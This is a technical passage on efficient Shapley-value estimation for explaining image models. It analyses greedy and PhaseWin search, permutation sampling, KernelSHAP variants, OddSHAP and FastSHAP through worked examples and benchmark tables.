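| Visible patches | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Two-sided score F | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

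A and C restore more of the prediction than the two ears, A and B, but a search that maximises F picks the ears because hiding them lowers the prediction far more. In a game like this, greedy search with the two-sided score reproduces the Shapley ranking, and rescoring after the first scan is unnecessary. That scan gives the same ranking as the mean of single insertion and single deletion.

For larger interactions, however, F increases by the interaction's full value when the search adds the first member of the group, stays the same for the members in between, and increases by the full value again for the last. This helps with the wedding photograph, because the bride and the groom each have a gain of 1 from the start. It hardly helps when the score needs ten patches, because the search finds one immediately, but the other nine then have gains of zero until only one is missing.

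F also has the same values for a group in which every patch is necessary as for one in which any patch is enough. In both cases, F is 1 after the first patch and 2 after the last. But after one patch, v is 1 if any patch is enough and 0 if all ten are necessary.

### Skipping most of the rescoring

Submodularity would make greedy search faster as well as safer. A patch's gain could never grow during the search, so an old gain would be an upper limit on the current one. Suppose the two best remaining patches had gains of 0.30 and 0.20 at the last scan, and rescoring the first gives 0.25. The search can accept that patch without rescoring any others. This "lazy" version, which Michel Minoux published in 1978, makes the same choices as ordinary greedy search, though in the worst case it still rescores every remaining patch. Without submodularity, an old gain can be lower than the current one,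 as when the ear's gain rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

Greedy search can choose a fixed number k of n patches in linear time when the score is a monotone submodular function. In 2015 Mirzasoleiman and colleagues proposed scoring only a random sample of (n/k) ln(1/ε) patches at each step, or n ln(1/ε) in total. The expected score is at least 1 − 1/e − ε times the best possible score. Choosing eight of 196 patches with ε = 0.1 takes about 450 evaluations instead of 1,540. The method doesn't suit a full ranking, because when k equals n each sample contains only two or three patches, and the top-ranked patch is only the best of the first sample. In the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues avoid random sampling because it may miss important evidence.

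PhaseWin is an attempt to produce a full ranking in linear time without assuming that the score is submodular. It divides the search into phases, and each starts by scanning all remaining regions. The region with the largest gain, called the anchor, is added to the ranking, and its gain becomes the reference for the phase.

Two thresholds, each a fixed fraction of the reference, then sort the other regions by the gains from that scan. Regions above the higher threshold enter a pool, regions below the lower one drop out, and the rest wait for the next phase. The algorithm places the best regions of the pool in a window, usually of 16, and rescores some or all of them with the anchor visible. It accepts a region whose gain has held up, or sometimes delays it so that the search can try alternatives, and refills the window from the pool. If a new gain is too small compared with the reference,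 the phase ends and a new scan begins. (The experiments use an exit rule based on the ratios of successive scores.)

Suppose PhaseWin runs on the cat image with v as the score and half the reference as both the higher threshold and the exit limit. The first scan gives gains of 0.4 for each ear and 0.1 for the muzzle (C). Ear A becomes the anchor, ear B enters the pool, and the muzzle is left for a later phase. With A visible, B's gain is only 0.1, below the exit limit of 0.2, so the phase ends. In the next scan, the muzzle's gain is 0.2 and B's is 0.1, so the final order is A, C, B, the same as for greedy search. Ranking by the original gains would have put both ears first.

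### What the linear bound assumes

Gu and colleagues prove that PhaseWin's cost is linear if a few blocks of regions account for most of the gain. They assume that the regions fall into q blocks, such as the head, flank and legs of a zebra, and that

$$F(S)=\Phi(\text{blocks with a region in }S)+R(S)$$

Here Φ is monotone and submodular. The residual R covers everything else, and no region may add as much to R as the least valuable new block adds to Φ. A region from a new block therefore always beats one from a block that the search has already reached. Each anchor reaches a new block, so there are at most q + 1 phases. The number of evaluations is at most proportional to

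$$(q+1)\,n\,(f+1)$$

where f depends only on the window. If a finer grid splits the same three parts of the zebra into more regions, q stays the same and the cost grows in proportion to n. If there is a new block for every five regions, q is n/5 and the cost is quadratic again.

For the two-sided score, this assumption conflicts with the identity F(S) + F(N∖S) = 2v(N), a problem that Gu and colleagues don't discuss. If the search starts with a region that shares its block with at least one other, it reaches a new block, so the gain is at least the value of the least valuable block. If the search adds that region last, the block already has a visible region, so the gain is only a residual, which has to be smaller. But the identity makes these two gains equal, so the assumption can hold only if every block consists of a single region. In that case, q equals n and the bound is quadratic. The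 theorem could still apply to a search that uses v alone. A weaker assumption, covering only the early part of the search, would also avoid the conflict.

A second theorem uses the same block structure to guarantee the quality of the chosen regions. It assumes that the thresholds discard very little, that the region chosen from the window is nearly the best each time, and that every block the search hasn't reached still has at least one region under consideration. Under these conditions, the first k regions achieve at least about 63% of the best possible F, minus k times the limit on the residuals.

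To turn this into a guarantee for v, Gu and colleagues assume that F lies between two straight-line functions of v. Their counterexample shows that some link between the two scores is necessary. In it, the regions form a row, and v counts the neighbouring pairs with one region visible and one hidden. Swapping visible and hidden regions leaves v unchanged, and v(N) is zero, so F is zero for every set and cannot guide the search. For any finite image, some pair of lines will satisfy the assumption, but the guarantee is useful only if the lines are close together.

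### How PhaseWin compares with greedy search

Gu and colleagues ran their main ImageNet experiment on CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match images with text, and divided each photograph into about 50 superpixels. They explained the model's predictions for 5,000 correctly classified photographs and 2,000 misclassified ones. For the misclassified photographs, they looked for evidence for both the class the model had chosen and the true class.

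| Photographs and class explained | Greedy, insertion area | PhaseWin, insertion area | Greedy, evaluations | PhaseWin, evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0.8239 | 0.7990 | 1,736 | 872 |
| Misclassified, predicted class | 0.6837 | 0.6421 | 1,756 | 1,027 |
| Misclassified, true class | 0.4827 | 0.4291 | 1,756 | 1,046 |

On the correctly classified photographs, PhaseWin kept 97% of greedy search's insertion area with half as many evaluations. The deletion area rose from 0.139 to 0.163 (lower is better). The best method that doesn't search for sets was HSIC, which measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the model's output. Its insertion area was 0.676 after 1,536 evaluations. PhaseWin lost more on the misclassified photographs, especially when the target was the true class. Averaged over CLIP ViT-L/14 and two convolutional networks, it kept 95%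 of greedy search's insertion area for correct predictions but 87% for the true class of misclassified photographs.

(The two-sided score takes two evaluations per candidate, one with the region shown and one with it hidden, so greedy search on exactly 50 regions takes 2,550. The ImageNet figures correspond to about 41 regions, probably because the segmentation often produced fewer than requested.)

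Gu and colleagues tested 100 regions only on object detection and on grounding, where a model has to find the object that a phrase describes. These are the results for Grounding DINO's correct predictions:

| Dataset | Regions | Greedy, insertion area | PhaseWin, insertion area | Greedy, evaluations | PhaseWin, evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 50 | 0.520 | 0.479 | 2,549 | 537 |
| COCO | 100 | 0.546 | 0.514 | 10,100 | 2,853 |
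| RefCOCO | 50 | 0.728 | 0.701 | 2,291 | 630 |
| RefCOCO | 100 | 0.742 | 0.738 | 10,100 | 3,383 |
| LVIS, rare objects | 50 | 0.341 | 0.307 | 2,545 | 466 |
| LVIS, rare objects | 100 | 0.370 | 0.336 | 10,100 | 2,727 |

With 100 regions, PhaseWin used less than 35% as many evaluations as greedy search. But on COCO and LVIS, greedy search with 50 regions had a slightly higher insertion area than PhaseWin with 100, and used fewer evaluations. Using fewer, larger regions can therefore save as much computation as using a faster search.

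Doubling the number of regions on COCO multiplied PhaseWin's evaluations by 5.3, which is worse than quadratic growth. The reason is that Gu and colleagues also doubled the window and tightened the exit rule for the larger grid. In a separate test on COCO they kept both settings fixed:

| Regions | 50 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, evaluations | 2,549 | 4,133 | 10,100 |
| PhaseWin, evaluations | 537 | 707 | 1,193 |

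Here doubling the number of regions multiplied PhaseWin's evaluations by 2.2 and greedy search's by 4. PhaseWin's growth is close to linear, but only over a narrow range and for a single detector. The paper gives no insertion areas for the fixed settings at 64 and 100 regions, so the quality of those rankings is unknown. The main experiment used a larger window for 100 regions, presumably for a reason.

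The saving also depends on the model. With Florence-2 and 50 regions on COCO, PhaseWin reached nearly the same insertion area as greedy search with only 14% fewer evaluations (2,184 instead of 2,548). Florence-2 is the detector whose greedy curve got steeper. When regions strengthen one another, old gains quickly become unreliable, and the search has to rescore more often.

PhaseWin sometimes does better than greedy search, which is possible because neither finds the best order. With 100 regions, its insertion area was 0.505, against 0.498 for greedy search, on phrases for which Grounding DINO had chosen the wrong object, and 0.216 against 0.210 on COCO objects that the detector had missed. Greedy search scored higher on COCO objects that the detector had put in the wrong category, with 0.336 against 0.302.

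On image classification, PhaseWin's insertion area was 0.041 lower than greedy search's on average across 27,000 comparisons. The 13.1% of comparisons with a gap larger than 0.10 accounted for 54% of greedy search's total advantage. Gu and colleagues attribute the large gaps to superpixels that are too small, which split the evidence into fragments with unstable gains. For the three images with the largest gaps, using fewer and larger regions nearly closed the gap.

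Their conclusion that these cases are an artefact of the segmentation, and not a real advantage of greedy search, is too strong. Greedy search found the evidence with the same segmentation, by rescoring every region, and three images picked for their extreme gaps can't explain thousands of others. The average gap is small without the worst cases, but removing the largest gaps always lowers the average.

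### Judging a search by its own objective

Gu and colleagues measure the faithfulness of a ranking mainly by its insertion and deletion areas. The two-sided score is nearly the same quantity. Let P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ be the sets of regions that are visible after each step of a ranking. Averaging F over them gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}F(P_t)=\text{insertion area}-\text{deletion area}+v(N)$$

Greedy search and PhaseWin are designed to maximise the next term of this sum at each step. The equation holds as long as the search and the test use the same score and the same masking. When such a method beats a gradient map by 0.82 to 0.44 on insertion area, the result mostly confirms that the method does well on the quantity it optimises.

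PhaseWin and greedy search pursue the same objective, so comparing them is not circular in this way. The comparison shows how close PhaseWin, the faster method, comes to matching greedy search. But a high insertion area is still only weak evidence that a ranking describes how the model used the whole image.

A different measure gives a different order. For μ-fidelity, the tester hides random sets of regions and correlates the drop in the score with the total importance that the map gives to those regions. On correctly classified photographs with CLIP ViT-L/14, the results were:

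| Method | Insertion area | μ-fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.421 | 0.189 |
| Plain gradients | 0.440 | 0.188 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.174 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.172 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.151 |

The gradient maps ranked last on insertion area but first on μ-fidelity. The differences in μ-fidelity are small, and on a convolutional version of CLIP, greedy search scored slightly higher than both gradient maps. The metric also favours maps whose values add up correctly over random sets, which is not the goal of a search for small sufficient sets.

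A search can also find evidence for more than one answer in the same photograph. On the 2,000 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified, greedy search found sets of regions that raised the model's confidence in its wrong answer to 0.89 on average. Other sets from the same photographs raised its confidence in the true class to 0.74. Some of this is useful for diagnosis, because the true object is in the picture and hiding a distraction can reveal it. But some of the increase in confidence may come from trying more than a thousand masked images and keeping the best. Running the same search for a randomly chosen class would help measure that effect, but Gu and colleagues report no such control.

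The evaluation would be less circular if it tested the ranking with a kind of masking the search never used, as Sumiyasu and colleagues did with noise and fog.

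## How accurate is random sampling for the same number of model runs?

Random sampling needs no assumption about how patches interact. Its simplest form, permutation sampling, draws a random order, reveals the patches one at a time in that order, and records what each adds to the score. After M orders, each patch's estimate is the average of its recorded contributions:

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi_k}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi_k})\bigr]$$

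Every order is equally likely, so a patch's expected contribution in one random order is its average over all n! orders, which is the Shapley value. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that a single estimate may be too high or too low but the errors average to zero over many repetitions. This holds whether the patches are redundant, contribute only in combination, or cancel each other out.

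If a patch's contribution has a standard deviation of σ across orders, its average over M random orders has a standard error of σ/√M, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the three-patch cat image, the six possible contributions of ear A have a standard deviation of 0.14, so an estimate from 100 random orders would typically be within about 0.014 of the correct value, 0.3.

With 196 patches and a standard deviation of 0.1 for each, a standard error of 0.01 needs 100 orders, or about 19,600 evaluations. Storing the scores of the blank and full images, which every order shares, reduces this to 19,502. A full greedy order takes almost the same number, 19,306.

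Whether 0.01 is accurate enough depends on the size of the Shapley values. If any one of the 196 patches is enough for the full score of 1, as in the redundancy game, each patch has a Shapley value of 0.005, and its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.07 across random orders. After 100 orders the standard error is 0.007, which is larger than the value itself. Reducing the error to a tenth of the value would take 19,500 orders, or 3.8 million evaluations, which is about an hour at 1,000 per second.

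This affects the ImageNet comparison by Sumiyasu and colleagues, who estimated Shapley values from 200 samples. If each sample was a full ordering, the standard error in this game would be 0.005, about as large as the value itself.

### Pairing each order with its reverse

A cheap improvement is to follow each random order with the same order reversed. For ear A in the cat image, every such pair gives the exact answer:

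| Order and its reverse | A adds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.3 |

The same is true of B and C. In any order, the whole interaction between two patches goes to the later one. Reversing the order swaps them, so averaging the two orders gives each patch half the interaction, which is its correct share. An order and its reverse therefore give exact Shapley values for any image without interactions among three or more patches. For 196 patches, this takes 392 evaluations, two fewer than averaging the insertion and deletion scores, which is also exact under that condition.

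The two methods give different results when there is a three-way interaction. In the version of the cat image with a full score of 0.95, a pair of orders gives A 0.375 if A comes first or last and 0.3 if it comes in the middle. The average over the three positions is the correct value, 0.35, so sampling more pairs brings the estimate closer to it. The mean of insertion and deletion remains 0.375 however often the analyst repeats it.

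Pairing helps less as interactions involve more patches. If the score needs all of t patches, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimate by (t − 2)/(t − 1) for the same total number of orders. This factor is zero for two patches, one half for three, and eight ninths for ten.

### KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling uses each score for at most two patches, the one that has just appeared and the one that appears next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with their SHAP framework, uses each score for every patch. It looks for the additive game that best fits the real one:

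$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\varnothing\neq S\subsetneq N} w_{|S|}\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w_s=\frac{1}{s(n-s)\binom ns}$$

The φᵢ must also add up to v(N) − v(∅). Abraham Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the solution to this weighted regression, taken over all coalitions, is the Shapley value. For three patches, all six partly masked images have the same weight:

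| Visible patches | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The squared differences add up to 0.06, and no other three numbers that sum to 0.8 give a smaller total.

KernelSHAP evaluates a random sample of coalitions and solves the regression on that sample. If it drew only {A} and {C}, it would assign 0.4 to A, 0.1 to C and the remaining 0.3 to B. The estimates approach the Shapley values as it samples more coalitions, and they are exact when it samples all of them.

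### Coalitions and their complements

KernelSHAP has a paired version too. For each coalition S it draws, it also evaluates the complement, which hides the visible patches and shows the hidden ones. The last row of the table suggests why this helps. The complements {A} and {B, C} both miss the additive fit by +0.1, and the complements {C} and {A, B} both miss it by −0.1.

In the OddSHAP paper (February 2026), Fumagalli and colleagues explain this by splitting the value function into an odd and an even part:

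$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}2,\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}2$$

| Visible patches | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Odd part | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Even part | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. Suppose patch i joins a set P in some order. In the reversed order, it joins the patches that are neither i nor in P. The even part gives a coalition and its complement the same score, so i's contributions to it in the two orders cancel.

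For the cat image, the odd part is additive. Revealing A raises it by 0.3 whatever else is visible, and revealing C raises it by 0.2. The same holds for every image that has only pairwise interactions. (The two-sided score that LiMA and PhaseWin build on is v(N) plus twice the odd part, which is why it reproduced the Shapley ranking of these patches.)

With paired samples, the regression splits into two separate regressions, one for each part, and the even part's errors no longer affect the estimates. This generalises a result that Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) published a month earlier in *PolySHAP*. They extend KernelSHAP with a coefficient for each chosen group of patches, which applies when the whole group is visible. Each patch's Shapley value is then its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of each group it belongs to. They prove that paired KernelSHAP returns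 the same Shapley values as a paired fit with a coefficient for every pair of patches, provided the sample is large enough to determine all those coefficients.

For 196 patches, the second-order fit has 19,306 coefficients and needs at least about that many evaluations. Paired KernelSHAP gets the same benefit by fitting only 196 coefficients. If the patches have only pairwise interactions, 392 evaluations determine every Shapley value exactly: two for each of 195 suitable pairs of coalitions, and one for each of the two end images.

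The PolySHAP paper conjectured that the pattern continues at higher orders, and the OddSHAP paper proved it. With paired samples, a third-order fit gives the same Shapley values as a fourth-order fit, and so on. An analyst using paired samples therefore gains nothing from two-patch terms and has to add three-patch terms to improve the estimates. For 196 patches, a complete third-order model has about 1.26 million coefficients, so a full fit isn't practical.

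OddSHAP keeps only the groups of patches that seem to matter. It evaluates paired coalitions and fits an ensemble of decision trees to the scores. It then extracts the strongest interactions among an odd number of patches from the trees, using a basis in which each term is purely odd or purely even, and repeats the KernelSHAP regression with these terms added. By default the regression has one term for every ten evaluations, so with 196 patches it includes no interactions until the budget exceeds 1,960. Below that, the method returns the Shapley values of the trees. Regression time grows with the cube of the budget, and Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions when the budget is large.

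### How many evaluations are enough?

Theoretical guarantees for these methods depend on how the coalitions are drawn and how error is measured. In *Adalina* (April 2026), Li, Yu and Low study unbiased KernelSHAP, which replaces the regression with an average. It draws a size s with probability q_s, then a random coalition S of that size. It adds v(S)/(q_s s) to the tally of each patch in S and subtracts v(S)/(q_s(n − s)) from that of every other patch. Each patch's estimate is its tally divided by the number of draws, plus an equal share of v(N) − v(∅).

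The original KernelSHAP draws many samples in which nearly everything is hidden or nearly everything is visible. LeverageSHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, makes every coalition size equally likely. They chose this distribution to match the coalitions' leverage scores, which measure how much each data point can change the fitted coefficients. Adalina's distribution lies between the two. In the table, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and the last column omits constant factors.

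| Method | Probability of size s is proportional to | Samples with one patch visible or one hidden, n = 196 | What ε bounds | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, original sampling | 1/(s(n − s)) | 17% | distance from the Shapley values | (n log n/ε²) log(1/δ) |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, leverage sampling | 1 | 1% | distance from the Shapley values | (n log n/ε²) log(1/δ) |
| Adalina | 1/√(s(n − s)) | 5% | distance from the Shapley values | (n/ε²) log(1/δ) |
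| LeverageSHAP (regression) | 1 | 1% | relative excess error of the additive fit | n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) |

The first three bounds, from Li and colleagues, apply when the scores stay within a fixed range as n grows. Distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all patches. An earlier variant of unbiased KernelSHAP used the same sampling distribution as Adalina, and Li and colleagues show that this variant has the same linear bound.

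The LeverageSHAP bound, which the PolySHAP paper restates, depends less strongly on ε, but its guarantee is different. It keeps the squared error of the additive fit within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible. In the cat image the smallest possible error is 0.06, so ε = 0.5 allows an error of up to 0.09. Estimates of 0.38 for A and 0.22 for B would satisfy the bound, although the correct value for both is 0.3. Stronger interactions make the best additive fit worse, so the guarantee allows larger errors in the Shapley values. In an additive game the best fit has no error, so the estimates must be exact.

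Even with a bound that is linear in n, keeping the error at a fixed fraction of the average value also takes a number of evaluations that grows with n². As n grows, the average value shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the typical error per patch at a fixed distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. For 196 patches, a distance of 0.14 corresponds to a typical error of 0.01 per patch, which is about twice the average value of 0.005 if the total credit is 1.

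The constants are also large. With scores between −1 and 1, Adalina's theorem requires about 13.6 million evaluations for a distance of 0.14 with 95% confidence. The version without Adalina's adaptive step needs about 1.3 million by its own theorem. Both theorems allow for the worst possible value function, and their proofs use loose bounds, so an ordinary image may need far fewer evaluations.

The adaptive step subtracts the average score from every score before weighting it. This leaves the Shapley values almost unchanged, because a constant score gives no patch any credit, but it reduces the noise. KernelSHAP can do better still by subtracting a line that rises with the number of visible patches. For the cat image, the effect on the expected squared error, added up over the three patches, is as follows:

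| Subtracted from each score | Expected squared error after 100 samples |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.0129 |
| the average score, 0.43 | 0.0017 |
| 0.27 for each visible patch | 0.0007 |

(The second row leaves out the small extra error from estimating the average.) This fits Li and colleagues' experiments, in which unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes much more accurate than Adalina for Shapley values. Adalina did consistently well on related measures such as the Banzhaf value.

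*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that many estimators, openly or implicitly, approximate v with a simpler function h whose Shapley values are known, and sample only to estimate the error in that approximation. The leading term of the expected squared error is then the variance of the weighted difference v(S) − h(S), divided by the number of samples. This term reliably approximates the full error once the number of samples exceeds n by a factor that grows like a power of log n. At a fixed budget, an estimator can then reduce the error by using an h closer to v or by choosing better coalitions to sample. The paper's method, EASE, uses a first batch of samples to choose both.

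Pairing doesn't always reduce the error. In an additive game, a coalition's score determines its complement's score once the scores of the end images are known, so the second evaluation adds no information. For unbiased KernelSHAP, Li and colleagues prove that pairing helps whenever the scores never change sign, which is true of probabilities but not necessarily of logits. If the average score is subtracted first, pairing helps unless a coalition's score and its complement's tend strongly to move in opposite directions.

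### Measured errors

Measuring the error of an estimate requires exact Shapley values, so benchmarks with neural networks use few players. The table below adds more methods and datasets to the OddSHAP paper's results for the vision transformer with 16 patches. The new columns are for tree models on three tabular datasets and a language model that scores 14-token film reviews. Each column covers 30 predictions, with a budget of about 100 evaluations per player.

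| Mean squared error | ImageNet, n = 16 | Film reviews, n = 14 | Cancer, n = 30 | Health survey, n = 79 | Crime, n = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1,705 | 1,440 | 2,281 | 5,864 | 11,126 |
| Permutation sampling | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.75 |
| Tree proxy | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 |
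| RegressionMSR | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 |

For the photographs, these errors correspond to about 0.011 per patch for permutation sampling, 0.006 for LeverageSHAP and 0.003 to 0.004 for RegressionMSR and OddSHAP. Permutation sampling completes about 114 orders with this budget, so its error implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.12 per order, close to the 0.1 in the earlier calculation. Its squared error is inversely proportional to the budget, so it would need about nine times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP.

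RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP on the photographs and the film reviews. It fits trees to the sampled scores, computes the trees' exact Shapley values, and uses the samples to correct for the trees' mistakes. The tree proxy leaves out the correction, and on the photographs its squared error was more than four times as high. OddSHAP's clearest advantage is on the larger tabular problems.

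The PolySHAP experiments covered four image tasks: ResNet18 with 14 superpixels, vision transformers with 9 and 16 patches, and CIFAR-10 images with 16 players. Fumagalli and colleagues report the estimation errors as curves. With unpaired samples, adding interaction terms generally made the estimates more accurate. With paired samples, they single out the full third-order fit as the best method on five datasets, all of them tabular.

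For individual pixels, Li and colleagues used small tree ensembles of ten boosting rounds, because tree algorithms can compute their exact Shapley values. They allowed 100 evaluations per player on Fashion-MNIST clothing images (784 players, 78,400 evaluations in total) and 20 per player on small CIFAR images (3,072 players, 61,440 in total). The estimators can therefore run at pixel scale, but the results, again published as curves, come from models whose interactions may be much simpler than a neural network's.

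### Training a network to predict the values

Sampling estimates the Shapley values anew for each image. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a second network, the explainer, to output all the values for an image in one forward pass.

Training the explainer requires no exact Shapley values. Each step draws an image, a class and a random coalition, and the explainer predicts a value for each player. The loss is the squared difference between the coalition's actual score and the sum of its members' predicted values, which is KernelSHAP's regression error. With unlimited data and a flexible enough explainer, minimising this loss gives exact Shapley values.

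Jethani and colleagues measured the accuracy on tabular data. This is how many evaluations the sampling methods needed to match FastSHAP on datasets of census records (12 features), news articles (60) and company bankruptcies (96):

| Method | Evaluations to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| Paired KernelSHAP | 250 to 1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300 to 1,000 |
| Permutation sampling with paired orders | 200 to 500 |

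Once trained, FastSHAP is hundreds of times faster than sampling, but its accuracy is modest. With 96 features, 500 evaluations cover only about five random orderings of the features. An analyst who needs more accuracy can keep sampling, whereas the FastSHAP explainer's error is fixed once training ends.

Training FastSHAP on 10,000 images, with 32 coalitions per image and 100 passes over the data, would take 32 million model evaluations. That is enough for 64,000 separate explanations at 500 evaluations each. FastSHAP therefore suits cases where the model is fixed and a very large number of explanations is needed.

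We can't judge the explainer's accuracy from its training loss. Even the exact Shapley values leave a squared error of 0.06 on the cat image, because no additive game fits its scores exactly, and nobody knows this minimum for a large image. Jethani and colleagues report that the explainer gets better inclusion and exclusion scores on images than gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM. Like insertion and deletion curves, these scores test a ranking, not the distance from the Shapley values.

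One possible remedy, based on the framework of Liu and colleagues, is to take the explainer's output as the simple function h and use some evaluations to correct it. The corrected estimate would be unbiased even if the explainer is poor, but an additive h can't remove the noise that interactions cause.

### Noise, bias and repeated runs

Sampling noise shrinks with more model runs, and the analyst can estimate it from the spread of the contributions across orders. Repeating a one-pass score on the same image returns the same numbers, so repetition doesn't reduce or reveal its bias.

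When the budget is small, the biased single-insertion score can still be closer to the Shapley value than an estimate from permutation sampling. If single insertion is off by 0.02 for a patch whose contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, permutation sampling needs 25 random orders to reach the same typical error. For 196 patches, that takes nearly 4,900 evaluations, compared with 197 for single insertion. If single insertion is off by 0.1 instead, permutation sampling needs only one order to match it.

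A low average error doesn't guarantee a useful map, however. In the game where any one of 196 patches is enough, single deletion gives every patch zero. This blank map is off by only 0.005 per patch because the correct values are also close to zero. Permutation sampling needs about 195 orders, or 38,000 evaluations, before its typical error is that small.

Noise can also reorder patches with similar values. Suppose two patches differ by 0.002 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The estimates rank them incorrectly 44% of the time. If each contribution has a standard deviation of 0.1, reducing this to 5% would take about 13,500 random orders, which is 2.6 million evaluations for 196 patches.

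*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of reordering happens. The researchers explained the same predictions of the same trained models five times, on four tabular datasets with 8 to 16 features. Each run filled in missing features from a new random sample of 100 data rows. For a transformer trained on a credit dataset with ten features, two runs of KernelSHAP disagreed about the most important feature 43% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the feature with the largest average importance stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs.

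The disagreement on the credit data came mainly from the random sample of data rows. Changing the sample changes the value function, so each run computed the Shapley values of a slightly different game. Too few coalitions can't explain the disagreement, because ten features have 1,024 coalitions and the budget allowed for all of them. Image explanations vary in the same way if they fill hidden patches from a random sample of other photographs, but not if they use a fixed grey baseline. Drawing more coalitions won't remove this variation.

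The values changed little between runs. On all four datasets, the distance between two runs exceeded a randomised reference level in 0% of comparisons, after rounding. But on the credit data, the transformer's top three features changed by more than the corresponding reference level in 49% of comparisons. The ranking could be unstable even for high-confidence predictions.

Replacing the random rows with cluster centres made repeated runs agree much better, but moved the values away from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons for cluster centres and 6% for random rows.
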